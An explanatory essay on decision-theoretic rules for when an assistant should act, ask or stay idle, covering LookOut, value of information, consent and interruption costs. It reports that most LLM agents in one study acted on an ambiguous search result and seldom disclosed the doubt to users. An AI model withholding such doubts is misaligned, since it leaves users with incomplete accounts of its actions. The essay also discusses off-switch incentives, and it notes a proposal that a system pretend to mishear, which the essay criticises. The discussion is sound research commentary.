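Asking takes time, and the delay can cause harm. Consider a home system that can close a gas valve when it suspects a leak. Suppose the loss is 100 for a missed leak, 6 for a needless closure, 0.6 for a needless question, and 40 for a question during a real leak, because gas escapes while the resident looks for the phone. Both of Horvitz's orderings still hold, but the worst case of asking is 40, compared with 6 for closing the valve. The orderings compare asking with acting separately for users who want the service and users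 who don't, so they don't guarantee that asking has the milder worst case overall. That also requires the loss from delaying a wanted action to be smaller than f.

The expected loss of asking is now 40p + 0.6(1 − p), so the system should close the valve without asking whenever p is above about 0.12. If the delay were harmless, asking would lose 0.6 in either case, and the threshold would be 0.90. Doctors may likewise waive informed consent in a genuine emergency, according to *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies*.

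A question can also disclose something private. In its hands-free mode, LookOut asked its questions aloud. A user who opens an email from a clinic in a shared office may not want colleagues to hear a program offer to schedule the appointment. If being overheard loses 9, the question is worse than silently opening an unwanted calendar window, which loses 6, and worse than failing to open a wanted one. The program should then never ask aloud and should use the single threshold of 0.6. Asking in a text box is better because it removes most of the loss. Hands-free LookOut also announced its confident actions aloud, so acting in that mode could have disclosed just as much.

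Some actions are so trivial and easy to undo that a question about them is more annoying than a mistake. If dismissing an unwanted calendar window loses only 0.3, half as much as a question, LookOut should never ask. It should open the calendar when p is above 0.3/4.3, or about 0.07, and otherwise do nothing.

But the loss is this small only if the user notices the mistake. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language-model agents a reversible action. The search tool showed one matching record but reported that there were two. Twelve agents acted in some runs, and 11 of those told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

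### Asking for information and asking for permission

A program can ask the user a question to learn what they want or to get permission to act. Horvitz's patent calls the middle option "suggested action with user approval". If the user says yes to such a suggestion, the program gets both the information and the permission.

Pochampally's *DelegationBench* (2026) uses 156 short scenarios for AI agents to distinguish requests for missing facts from requests for permission. If two files have the same name, an agent may have to ask which one the user wants, because it lacks a fact. Before deleting a file for good, it may have to ask for permission even when it knows every fact. The two kinds of question also need different answers. Whenever agents stopped to ask something, Pochampally replied with the same approval. They went on to take the action in 117 of 120 cases after simple requests for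 permission, but in only a third of cases after questions about timing, because the reply didn't include a time.

In the three-option model, asking is useful only because the answer may change what the program does. At p = 1 the answer can't change anything, so asking just loses c. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same result for a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

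With the calendar's numbers, the action is worth 4 with probability p and −6 with probability 1 − p, compared with zero for switching off. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of 4p and 6(1 − p), which is 1.5 at p = 0.75, 0.3 at p = 0.95 and zero at p = 1. The game has no penalty for waiting. If waiting loses 0.6, the robot should wait only when the advantage is greater than 0.6, which gives LookOut's ask zone again.

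In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns from the human's stated preferences. They conclude that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. On this account, the robot asks permission only to get information, so it has no reason to ask if it is already certain what the human wants.

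Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot may know exactly what a person values and still lack a fact that the person has. For example, a program can be sure that the user wants a folder emptied without knowing that a colleague still needs one of the files. This gives a confident program more reason to ask, but still only because it may be missing information.

### Whether confidence can replace permission

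One view is that grave actions need no separate rule, because a large enough f covers them. Suppose a program can permanently delete documents, with f = 600 for an unwanted deletion and c = 0.6. The upper threshold is 1 − 0.6/600 = 0.999, so at p = 0.9995 the program deletes without asking. In 10,000 such cases it makes about five unwanted deletions and loses 3,000, while asking every time would lose 6,000. Anyone who finds five lost documents intolerable presumably thinks that f should be higher. At f = 6,000 the threshold is 0.9999, and the program would ask in these cases.

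The opposing view is that the user is entitled to a say, however well the program predicts the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how medicine moved during the twentieth century from "doctor knows best" to putting patients in charge of their own care, and raises the question of why doctors need consent even when requiring it leaves the patient less healthy. One possible answer draws on Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, which distinguishes two concerns about autonomy, nonalienation and sovereignty. Roughly, nonalienation means that what happens to a person fits what they care about, and sovereignty means that the decision is theirs. A correct guess can give the user a result that fits what they care about, but the program has still made the decision. On this view, the users who wanted the other 9,995 deletions also have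 a complaint, because nobody asked them.

Horvitz's model can represent part of this complaint. Suppose acting without permission loses 1 even when the user wanted the result. Asking loses only 0.6, so it is better than acting at every p, including p = 1, which means users prefer a question even before an action they want. But if questions became more tedious and c rose to 2, the program could again act without asking when it was confident. Someone who believes the program owes it to users to ask permission would not accept that this obligation ends because asking has become a nuisance.

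Whether a program can infer permission without asking depends on what counts as giving it. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, asks whether a mental attitude is enough for consent or whether some outward behaviour is required. If an attitude is enough, a program could in principle estimate the probability that it already has permission. It would have to estimate more than p, because a user can want a document gone without wanting a program to delete it. If outward behaviour is required, no estimate of the user's state of mind is enough.

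Requiring permission doesn't remove the need for estimates, because somebody still has to interpret what the user permitted. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a program can check for certain whether an action stays within a budget or a list of allowed files, but can only estimate whether it matches the user's intent. If even a tiny chance of misreading an instruction made an action unauthorised, a program could never act on instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for rights in general. A right against any increase in the risk of death would forbid other people to drive in one's town, yet it is hard to say how small a risk must be to not violate the right.

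Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if, for each claim behind the action, the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. In their example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search results give a count of two reservations but show only one. Because the standard has no probability threshold, the agent must look at the other reservation or ask which one the user means, even if it is 99.9 per cent sure. They cite the principle of agency law that an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The rule is sensible for cancelling a flight but would be tiresome for opening a calendar.

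People seem more relaxed about permission when little is at stake. In one of Pochampally's comparisons, an agent proposes moving a meeting after the user has asked either for that change or only for a report on calendar conflicts. Across 12 such pairs, the share of human votes for acting fell from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent when the user hadn't requested the action, but most annotators still favoured acting in 8 of the 12. The ten AI models became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act. The annotators were three computer-science students judging invented cases, so their votes are only weak evidence of what users would accept, but they do count against requiring explicit permission for every small task.

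The case for requiring permission is stronger when a program would spend money, permanently delete files or write to other people. If it needs permission for such actions, it has no upper threshold above which it acts without asking. With m = 4 and c = 0.6, it does nothing below p = 0.15 and asks above it, even at p = 1. Users may learn to approve repeated requests by habit, but they can avoid some of these requests by giving permission in advance for a defined class of actions, such as payments under €20 to a named shop. The program can then use the ordinary thresholds within that class. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, a €15 payment can be within the limit but for something the user doesn't want.

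## What an answer is worth

Horvitz's model gives asking a fixed utility, 9.4 in the running example. That figure assumes that LookOut does the right thing after every answer, but the answers to some questions don't give it enough information to do so. To compare two questions, a designer therefore has to calculate the utility of asking each one from the actions that would follow its possible answers.

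In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate what an answer is worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), covered the case in which the cost of getting information is simply subtracted from the utility of the final decision. In *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984), Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal any unknown quantity, and calculated what his help would be worth to a company.

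### Before and after the answer

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it, leaving out the cost of asking:

V(before) = the highest expected utility of any action at the current p

V(after) = the sum, over all answers, of P(answer) × the highest expected utility of any action given that answer

value of information = V(after) − V(before)

At p = 0.75, the expected utility is 8.5 for opening the calendar and 7 for leaving it shut, so V(before) is 8.5. If LookOut asks whether the user wants the calendar, it does the right thing after either answer, for a utility of 10. The answer is therefore worth 1.5. Asking the question reduces utility by 0.6, so the net gain is 0.9.

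A less direct question is worth less, even if the user answers truthfully. Suppose LookOut asks "Are you going to reply to this message?", and 90 per cent of users who want the calendar say yes, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't. Of 100 messages with p = 0.6, the user wants the calendar for 60 and says yes to 54 of them. The user doesn't want it for the other 40 but says yes to 12 of them. After a yes, the probability that the user wants the calendar is 54/66, or 0.82, so LookOut opens it. After a no, the probability is 6/34, or 0.18, so LookOut leaves it shut. The 12 unwanted calendars lose 72 and the six misses lose 24, for a total of 96. Guessing without asking would lose 240, so each answer is worth 1.44, compared with 2.4 for an answer to the direct question.

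At p = 0.95, the same indirect question is worth nothing. Even if the user says no, the probability that they want the calendar is still 0.73, above the threshold of 0.6, so LookOut would open the calendar either way.

### Perfect information

An answer gives perfect information if it removes all the uncertainty that matters to the decision. The program then takes the right action and loses nothing. The expected value of perfect information is therefore the expected loss of the best action without it, as *Meeting 11*, a lecture from Linköping University, derives. The two expected losses are p · m for doing nothing and (1 − p) · f for acting, so

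expected value of perfect information = the smaller of p · m and (1 − p) · f

Asking is worthwhile when the value of perfect information is greater than c, so p · m and (1 − p) · f must both be greater than c. These conditions also gave the two thresholds, so the ask zone is the range of probabilities in which perfect information is worth more than c.

Perfect information is worth most at p*, where its value equals the closing cost, 2.4 in the running example. No answer to a question about the same decision can be worth more than perfect information, so a designer can reject any question that costs more than this maximum without estimating how users would answer it. For example, if a long form costs the user 3, LookOut should never show it, however informative the replies would be.

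### Value and uncertainty

Many systems choose questions by how much uncertainty the answer would remove. The usual measure is entropy, which for two possibilities is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. It doesn't depend on m or f, so it can't reflect how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose LookOut could also accept invitations in the user's name. A missed acceptance still loses 4, but an unwanted acceptance commits the user to a trip and loses 96. Without the option to ask, the threshold for accepting is 96/100, or 0.96.

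| p | Uncertainty in bits | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 3.60 |
| 0.96 | 0.24 | 3.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

Perfect information is worth almost twice as much at p = 0.96 as at p = 0.5, although it removes only a quarter as much uncertainty. At p = 0.5, doing nothing is clearly better, with an expected loss of 2 compared with 48 for accepting. At p = 0.96, both options have an expected loss of 3.84. If asking adds a loss of 3, LookOut should ask at 0.90 and 0.96 but not at 0.50. A rule that asked whenever uncertainty was above half a bit would make the opposite choice in all three cases.

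Howard found a similar mismatch in a bidding problem. A company bidding for a contract doesn't know its own cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to this, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The second range is only twice as wide as the first, but information about it is worth 27 times as much. Howard explained that a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost only keeps it from bidding on work that would lose money.

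### Why a free answer can't hurt on average

If c were zero, asking couldn't lower LookOut's expected utility, because it could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Asking would raise its expected utility if some answer could change the best action.

Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after a proof that I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) explains the proof with an analogy. A government that must impose one tax regime on the whole United States chooses the one that gives the highest total income. If it could choose the best regime for each state, total income would be at least as high, because no state would do worse than under the single regime. The states correspond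 to the possible answers, and the tax regimes to the actions a program can take.

The theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of information can still do harm. In a second paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard calculated how often this happens in the bidding problem. When the company learns its own cost and adjusts its bid, its profit falls with probability 7/32, stays the same with probability 19/32, and rises with probability 6/32. The increases are large enough to make the average change in profit positive.

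The proof also requires that the person choose the action with the highest expected utility and update probabilities by conditionalisation, which means replacing the old probability of a goal with its probability given the answer. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to people who are still unsure what they have learned. *The Value of Knowledge* describes such a case, in which an observation makes a claim highly probable but not certain. However, *Can free evidence be bad* argues that the theorem doesn't carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose.

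Looking must also not change the facts that determine whether the action succeeds, which is why the theorem is safest for a single decision-maker. If the rival in Howard's problem found out that the company had seen his bid, he could change it, and the information might then be worthless or even harmful. Similarly, a user who had no plans to use the calendar may decide to use it because LookOut's question mentioned it.

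Ahmed and Salow offer a stranger counterexample, an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they will think the number is probably even when it is odd. Whenever the number is even, they will think it is probably odd. Suppose a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Someone who hasn't looked won't bet, but someone who has looked will always buy the losing bet, so it is better not to look.

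The example works only if people can receive evidence without knowing exactly which evidence they have received, and Ahmed and Salow accept that this is disputed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as a general claim. The traditional defence, which Wheeler calls a piece of Bayesian lore, is that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. The clock example is not much of a worry for LookOut, because a program that shows a yes button and a no button can detect which one the user pressed. The more serious risk is that LookOut updates badly after a correct answer, because the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

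### The Bayesian Receptionist

In *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, Paek and Horvitz (1999) used the value of information to choose questions in a spoken dialogue. Their prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled requests that visitors bring to a front desk on Microsoft's campus, such as calling a shuttle. It estimated the probability of each goal a visitor might have with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one fact depends on others.

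If the visitor's most likely goal was probable enough, the Receptionist acted on it. If the goal was less probable, the Receptionist could ask the visitor to confirm it. If it was too improbable to be worth confirming, the Receptionist could gather more evidence by asking the visitor to repeat the request, say more about it, or answer a specific question. To find a specific question, it went through the words and other signals it might observe and calculated the expected utility of its best decision after each possible result.

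In one demonstration, a visitor hesitated twice before asking how to get to building 25. The Receptionist rated a shuttle as the most likely request and directions as a close second, but neither passed the threshold. It calculated that it should ask about the word "directions", which would distinguish between the two goals. A second network indicated that the system had probably failed to catch the words, so it apologised for possibly mishearing and asked, "Did you want directions?"

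Paek and Horvitz gave different questions different costs. Looking at the visitor has almost no cost to the visitor. Asking whether the request has to do with a particular word has a higher cost, and asking about an abstract concept such as transportation has a still higher one, because it can seem out of place. The cost also rises with each further question about the same request, perhaps exponentially. If LookOut's cost of 0.6 doubled each time, the third question about a message would have a cost of 2.4. Perfect information can be worth at most 2.4 in that example, so LookOut should never ask a third question.

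To estimate how irritating different replies would be, Paek and Horvitz asked people at Stanford to imagine a receptionist who hadn't understood them and to rate various replies. The 104 respondents clearly preferred being asked to repeat themselves to being told that the receptionist needed more information. Paek and Horvitz concluded that a system might sometimes do better to pretend that it had misheard when it had misunderstood. Their calculation supports this only because it counts irritation and leaves out any harm from misleading the visitor. Pretending may also be a poor way to get information, since a visitor who repeats the same words tells the system nothing new.

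### Value of information in language-model agents

The Receptionist's designers built its networks by hand, with help from real receptionists. Dong and colleagues replace the networks with a large language model. Their agent goes through the following steps:

1. It prompts the language model for a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It has the model suggest a few questions with a fixed set of answers. In the guessing tasks it suggests five.
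3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible goal would reply. Combined with the probabilities from the first step, this gives the probability of each reply.
4. The agent adds each imagined reply to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities of the goals again, and calculates the expected utility of the best action.
5. It averages these utilities over the replies, then subtracts the utility of acting now and the cost of the question. The result is the question's net value.
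6. If the highest net value is above zero, the agent asks that question and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts. It also acts when it reaches a set limit on questions.

In an example with invented numbers, LookOut assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user wanting to draft an appointment, 0.3 to wanting to see the week's calendar, and 0.2 to wanting neither. The right response has a utility of 10, opening the wrong thing has a utility of 4, and doing nothing when the user wanted something has a utility of 6. The best immediate action is to draft the appointment, with an expected utility of 7.

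| Question | Expected utility after the answer | Value | Net value at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to use the calendar? | 8.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Do you want to draft an appointment? | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

LookOut should ask the second question. If the user says yes, it drafts the appointment. If the user says no, LookOut still has to choose between showing the week and doing nothing. Another answer would then be worth 2.4, so it should ask again.

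Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks. In the first, the agent played Twenty Questions with 100 possible animals, for a reward of 1. In the second, it chose among 15 diagnoses based on real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third, it saw a user's choices in five rounds of flight selection and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. For the fourth, they removed details from the requests in an online shopping benchmark, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

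They compared the method with four simpler policies. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, and one let the language model decide whether it was unsure enough to ask. The fourth kept asking until the model's stated confidence in its best guess reached a fixed threshold, such as 90 per cent.

At 90 per cent confidence, a guess has a 10 per cent chance of missing the reward. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.1 when identifying an animal and 1.0 when making a diagnosis, so one confidence threshold can't suit both tasks. In an example from the paper, where each question costs 0.05, the threshold rule took 17 questions to settle on an alpaca, which was already its best guess after eight. In the medical case, it stopped after nine questions, 90 per cent confident in the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent asked fewer questions than the threshold rule about the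 animal and more about the patient.

The next table gives Gemini's combined results on the animal and medical tasks at five penalties per question. The paper's scores are consistent with ten animal games for every diagnosis, which makes the maximum score 20 before subtracting the penalties.

| Cost per question | Best simpler policy | Its score | Value-of-information score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
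| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The comparison favours the simpler policies, because Dong and colleagues tried nine settings for them and kept the best at each penalty for asking. A designer with a new task wouldn't know the best setting in advance. As the penalty rises, the best setting shifts from a 90 per cent threshold to a 50 per cent one and then to no questions at all, which supports their view that fixed thresholds need constant tuning. But the new method lost at the two highest penalties, where an unnecessary question does the most harm.

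The gains are also less certain than they look in the table. For the same model and tasks, an appendix gives the method a score of 4.05 at a cost of 0.05, only 0.26 above the best simpler policy. In the same appendix, at a cost of 0.01, GPT-4.1 scored 14.40 with a fixed 20 questions per animal and 14.14 with the new method. On flights, the method beat the simpler policies with both models. On shopping, it was about level with the best of them, and at a cost of 0.05 GPT-4.1 did slightly better by never asking. The method needs no tuned threshold, but someone still has to supply the rewards and the cost of a question. Dong and colleagues used the same cost for every question and leave more realistic costs to user research.

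### Looking one question ahead

The method calculates the value of each question as if the agent had to act right after the answer. If the probabilities are right, this can't make the agent ask too much on average, because it asks only when the value of a single answer outweighs the burden of asking. But it can make the agent stop asking too soon, since some answers are valuable only in combination.

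In Howard's bidding problem, knowing both the company's cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, while the values of knowing each alone add up to 28/96. The gap can be much larger. Suppose an assistant should accept an invitation only if the user wants to go and is free to travel, and each has an independent probability of 0.5. With m = 4 and f = 6, the assistant needs a probability of at least 0.6 to accept, and it starts at 0.25. A yes to either question raises this only to 0.5, so neither answer alone can change what the assistant does, and an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks. Knowing both answers would be worth 1.0. If each question subtracts 0.6 and the assistant asks the second only after a yes to the first, asking subtracts 0.9 on average, so it is still worthwhile. A single question covering both points would be better because it would subtract only 0.6.

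Twenty Questions has the same problem. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess is right one time in 100. After any yes-or-no question, it is right two times in 100 on average, so the answer is worth 0.01. "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it an aardvark?" are both worth this much, although the first removes far more uncertainty. If each question subtracts 0.05 from the score, an agent that looks only one question ahead will guess immediately, for an expected score of about 0.01. Seven questions that each halve the list would identify the animal, for a score of 0.65. Here, choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove works better than calculating the value of each one separately.

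The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, an agent has to estimate its new beliefs 10 times for one step, another 100 times for a second, and another 1,000 times for a third. A language model has to generate more text for each estimate.

The flight results suggest that the agent sometimes stopped asking questions too soon. When GPT-4.1 used the true penalty of 0.05 per question in its calculation, it asked 0.8 questions per flight and scored 0.25. When it used a penalty of 0.01 instead, it asked about 1.5 questions per flight and would have scored 0.28 even with 0.05 deducted for each one.

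Short lookahead can't explain the loss at a cost of 0.20, though. An agent with accurate probabilities should score at least as well on average as one that never asks, but this one scored almost a point less. Unless the result is due to chance, the model must have overestimated what the answers were worth. Dong and colleagues found that both models' probabilities matched the outcomes reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses.

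The animal games also show signs of overestimation. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 asked more than 11 questions per animal, but an agent that gave all 100 animals the same probability would have asked none. In the alpaca example, the model gave its best guess a 5 per cent chance of being right at the first question, but the agent valued a question at 0.26. Because the reply can only be yes, no or maybe, an answer can at most triple that chance to 15 per cent, a gain of 0.10. The 5 per cent and the 0.26 come from different prompts and may reflect different beliefs. Still, the high estimates probably helped in this game, because they kept the agent asking when an accurate one-step calculation would have stopped it.

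One possible source of such errors is that the language model estimates the probability afresh after each imagined reply. Under conditionalisation, the probabilities after the replies, weighted by how likely each reply is, must average to the current one. Suppose LookOut's current estimate is 0.7, and the model gives 0.95 after a yes and 0.75 after a no, with each reply equally likely. The average is 0.85, so the estimates are inconsistent. The formula gives the question a value of 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 penalty for asking, so LookOut would ask. But it would open the calendar after either reply, so the answer is worth nothing. A designer can catch this error by checking, before the program asks, whether any reply would change its action.

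## What an interruption costs the user

In the running example, every question causes the user a loss of 0.6, and Dong and colleagues likewise used one value for every question in a task. In practice, the loss varies widely. A question about the calendar hardly matters to a user who is already reaching for it, but it can make someone in the middle of a difficult paragraph lose their train of thought. A program that assumes the same loss for both users will ask the first too rarely or the second too often.

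### Five kinds of loss

A question can burden the user in five ways. It takes their attention from what they were doing, and they then need time to get back into it. These two losses make up the interruption cost. The user also has to read the question and choose an answer, waits longer for the service, and may be annoyed at being asked.

The user bears these losses even when the question is useful. If they say no, they avoid an unwanted calendar and the loss of 6 it would have caused, but they still had to stop and answer. If they say yes, they still had to answer and wait.

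Whether a user who wants the service also pays the interruption cost depends on what would have happened without the question. The model measures each loss from the best outcome available. For a user who wants the calendar, that outcome is a calendar that opens at once, which takes over the screen just as a question does. The question therefore adds only the answer and the delay. For a user who doesn't want the calendar, the best outcome is an undisturbed screen, so the question adds everything except the delay. Some invented numbers show how the losses might add up:

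| Loss from being asked | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it | User doesn't want it and is absorbed in other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost attention | 0 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Resuming the earlier task | 0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Answering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delay | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Annoyance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The first column would be different for a program that works in the background. If an agent can rename a folder of files without opening a window, acting takes none of the user's attention. A question then interrupts the user whether or not they want the files renamed, so the interruption should count against asking in both cases.

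### How long LookOut's users read before scheduling

Horvitz looked for the moment when users are ready for an offer of help. He had LookOut record how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. The time increased with message length, roughly following a sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. His published graph shows one user's data, on axes that run to 2,500 bytes (roughly 400 words) and ten seconds.

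LookOut used a default timing model based on these studies to decide how long to wait before offering help. It could also learn a user's own timing by fitting a series of straight lines to their reading times, or wait for a fixed period the user had chosen. If LookOut asked before the user had finished reading, the user might not know the answer yet. Waiting a few seconds did little harm, because the user wasn't ready to schedule anything.

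Reading times show when a question is likely to disturb the user least, but not how much an early question would disturb them. They also all come from messages that led the user to open the calendar, so they leave out people who didn't want the service, for whom the disruption matters most.

### Good and bad moments within a task

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, measured the effects of the same interruption at different moments. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note where each step began. They used these notes to predict that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most viewers had identified, and the worst would be during steps that viewers had divided up differently.

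They then gave 16 students three kinds of task: correcting a document, summarising a short film clip and finding a professor's publication on the web. During most of the tasks, a window with a paragraph of news filled the screen, and the student had to choose a headline for it. An experimenter watched the student's screen from another computer and sent the window at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one. In the document task, the predicted best moment was just after the student finished a correction, and the predicted worst was during one.

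The students rated each task afterwards. Annoyance was 56 per cent higher at the worst moments than at the best ones, and frustration was 49 per cent higher. Students also rated the program as 43 per cent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Annoyance was 43 per cent higher at random moments than at the best ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for avoiding bad moments than for finding the best ones.

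Timing had no significant effect on how long the students took over their tasks or how quickly they returned to them. Adamczyk and Bailey logged events only to the nearest second, so they could have missed short delays. Some of the annoyance may also be specific to their set-up, since the worst moment in the film task came while the clip was playing, and the window covered the picture.

### Faster work and more stress

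*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports a more surprising result about time. In the experiment, 48 people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. In one of these, the supervisor asked about human resources, for example how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, the questions were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

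| Average result | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure, out of 20 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort, out of 20 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails more than two minutes faster when a supervisor kept interrupting them, not counting the time spent dealing with the supervisor. They made no more errors and were no less polite. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. But after only about 20 minutes of work, the interrupted people experienced more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

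People in this experiment spent less time on the main task when they were interrupted, so a designer who looked only at that time would conclude that programs should interrupt people more. But resuming a task may still take time. Mark and colleagues point out that people could lose time just after each interruption and make it up by hurrying later, which the total time would not show.

Mark and colleagues also found no significant difference in time, stress or frustration between related and unrelated questions, although office workers in an earlier field study had said that related interruptions were helpful. This counts against assuming that a question about the calendar is harmless because the user is reading about a meeting. But the supervisor's related questions shared only a topic with the emails, whereas LookOut offers to do what may be the user's next step. Mark and colleagues cite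 a study in which interruptions that matched the task very closely did help.

In both experiments, people had to deal with the interruption at once. At work, they can finish a sentence first, but they can also get further from their task. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 colleagues for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. On average, they received 4.28 email alerts and 3.21 instant-message alerts an hour. Iqbal and Horvitz divided the time after an alert into preparation, when users may save a file or finish a sentence; diversion, when they deal with the alert and perhaps visit other programs; and resumption, when they work their way back to the original task. A task counted as resumed only once the user had spent more than 15 seconds in it.

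A program that times its question from when it appears until the user clicks "No" measures only part of the time the interruption takes. A yes-or-no question probably distracts the user less than an email, since they can answer it without opening another program. But if the question leads them to check their inbox as well, the program won't count that time.

### What people would pay to avoid an interruption

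Seconds and stress ratings don't add up to a single cost, and the thresholds need one on the same scale as m and f. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, used money. They asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each of several states, such as high, medium and low interruption cost. Since a program can't be sure which state the user is in, it weights the amounts by their probabilities:

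expected cost of interruption = the sum, over all states, of P(state given the evidence) × the cost of that interruption in that state

Suppose a user would pay $2 to avoid a call in the high state, 50 cents in the medium state and nothing in the low state. If the probabilities of these states are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected cost of a call is 40 + 25 + 0 = 65 cents.

The cost also depends on the form of the interruption. In one of Horvitz and Apacible's examples, a telephone call had the highest expected cost, followed by a pager. A small alert with a chime had a higher cost than a large silent one. For this user at least, LookOut could disrupt the user less by asking in a silent text box than by asking aloud.

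To predict the user's state, Horvitz and Apacible collected five hours of video from each person at work. Each person then watched the recording and marked when an interruption would have had a high, medium or low cost. From these labels, a program learned to predict the level using signs such as which application was open, whether someone was talking and whether the calendar showed a meeting. The table gives the share of two-second periods that different models classified correctly for two people:

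| Model | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the most common level | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Trained on the same person | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Trained on the other person | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Trained on three people together | 0.55 | 0.66 |

A model trained on one person was worse than no model when used on the other, while a model trained on three people, including these two, did better. This suggests that designers shouldn't assume everyone shows they are busy in the same way. The personal models may also be less accurate on a new day's work than they were in testing, because Horvitz and Apacible tested them on periods picked at random from the same five hours as the training data. Person 1's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 periods, so each level lasted about a minute and a half on average, and most test periods were close in time to training periods.

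Horvitz and Apacible don't report the amounts people gave, so their paper doesn't show whether people would typically pay cents or dollars to avoid an interruption. The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay. *Bayesphone* (2005) describes a later system for mobile phones that used the same approach. Users marked each meeting in their calendar as having a high, medium or low interruption cost, then stated what they would pay to stop the phone ringing at each level.

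To use such amounts in the three-option model, a designer also needs m and f in dollars. If a user would pay 40 cents to avoid a missed calendar, 60 cents to avoid an unwanted one and 6 cents to avoid a question, the thresholds are 0.15 and 0.90, as in the running example.

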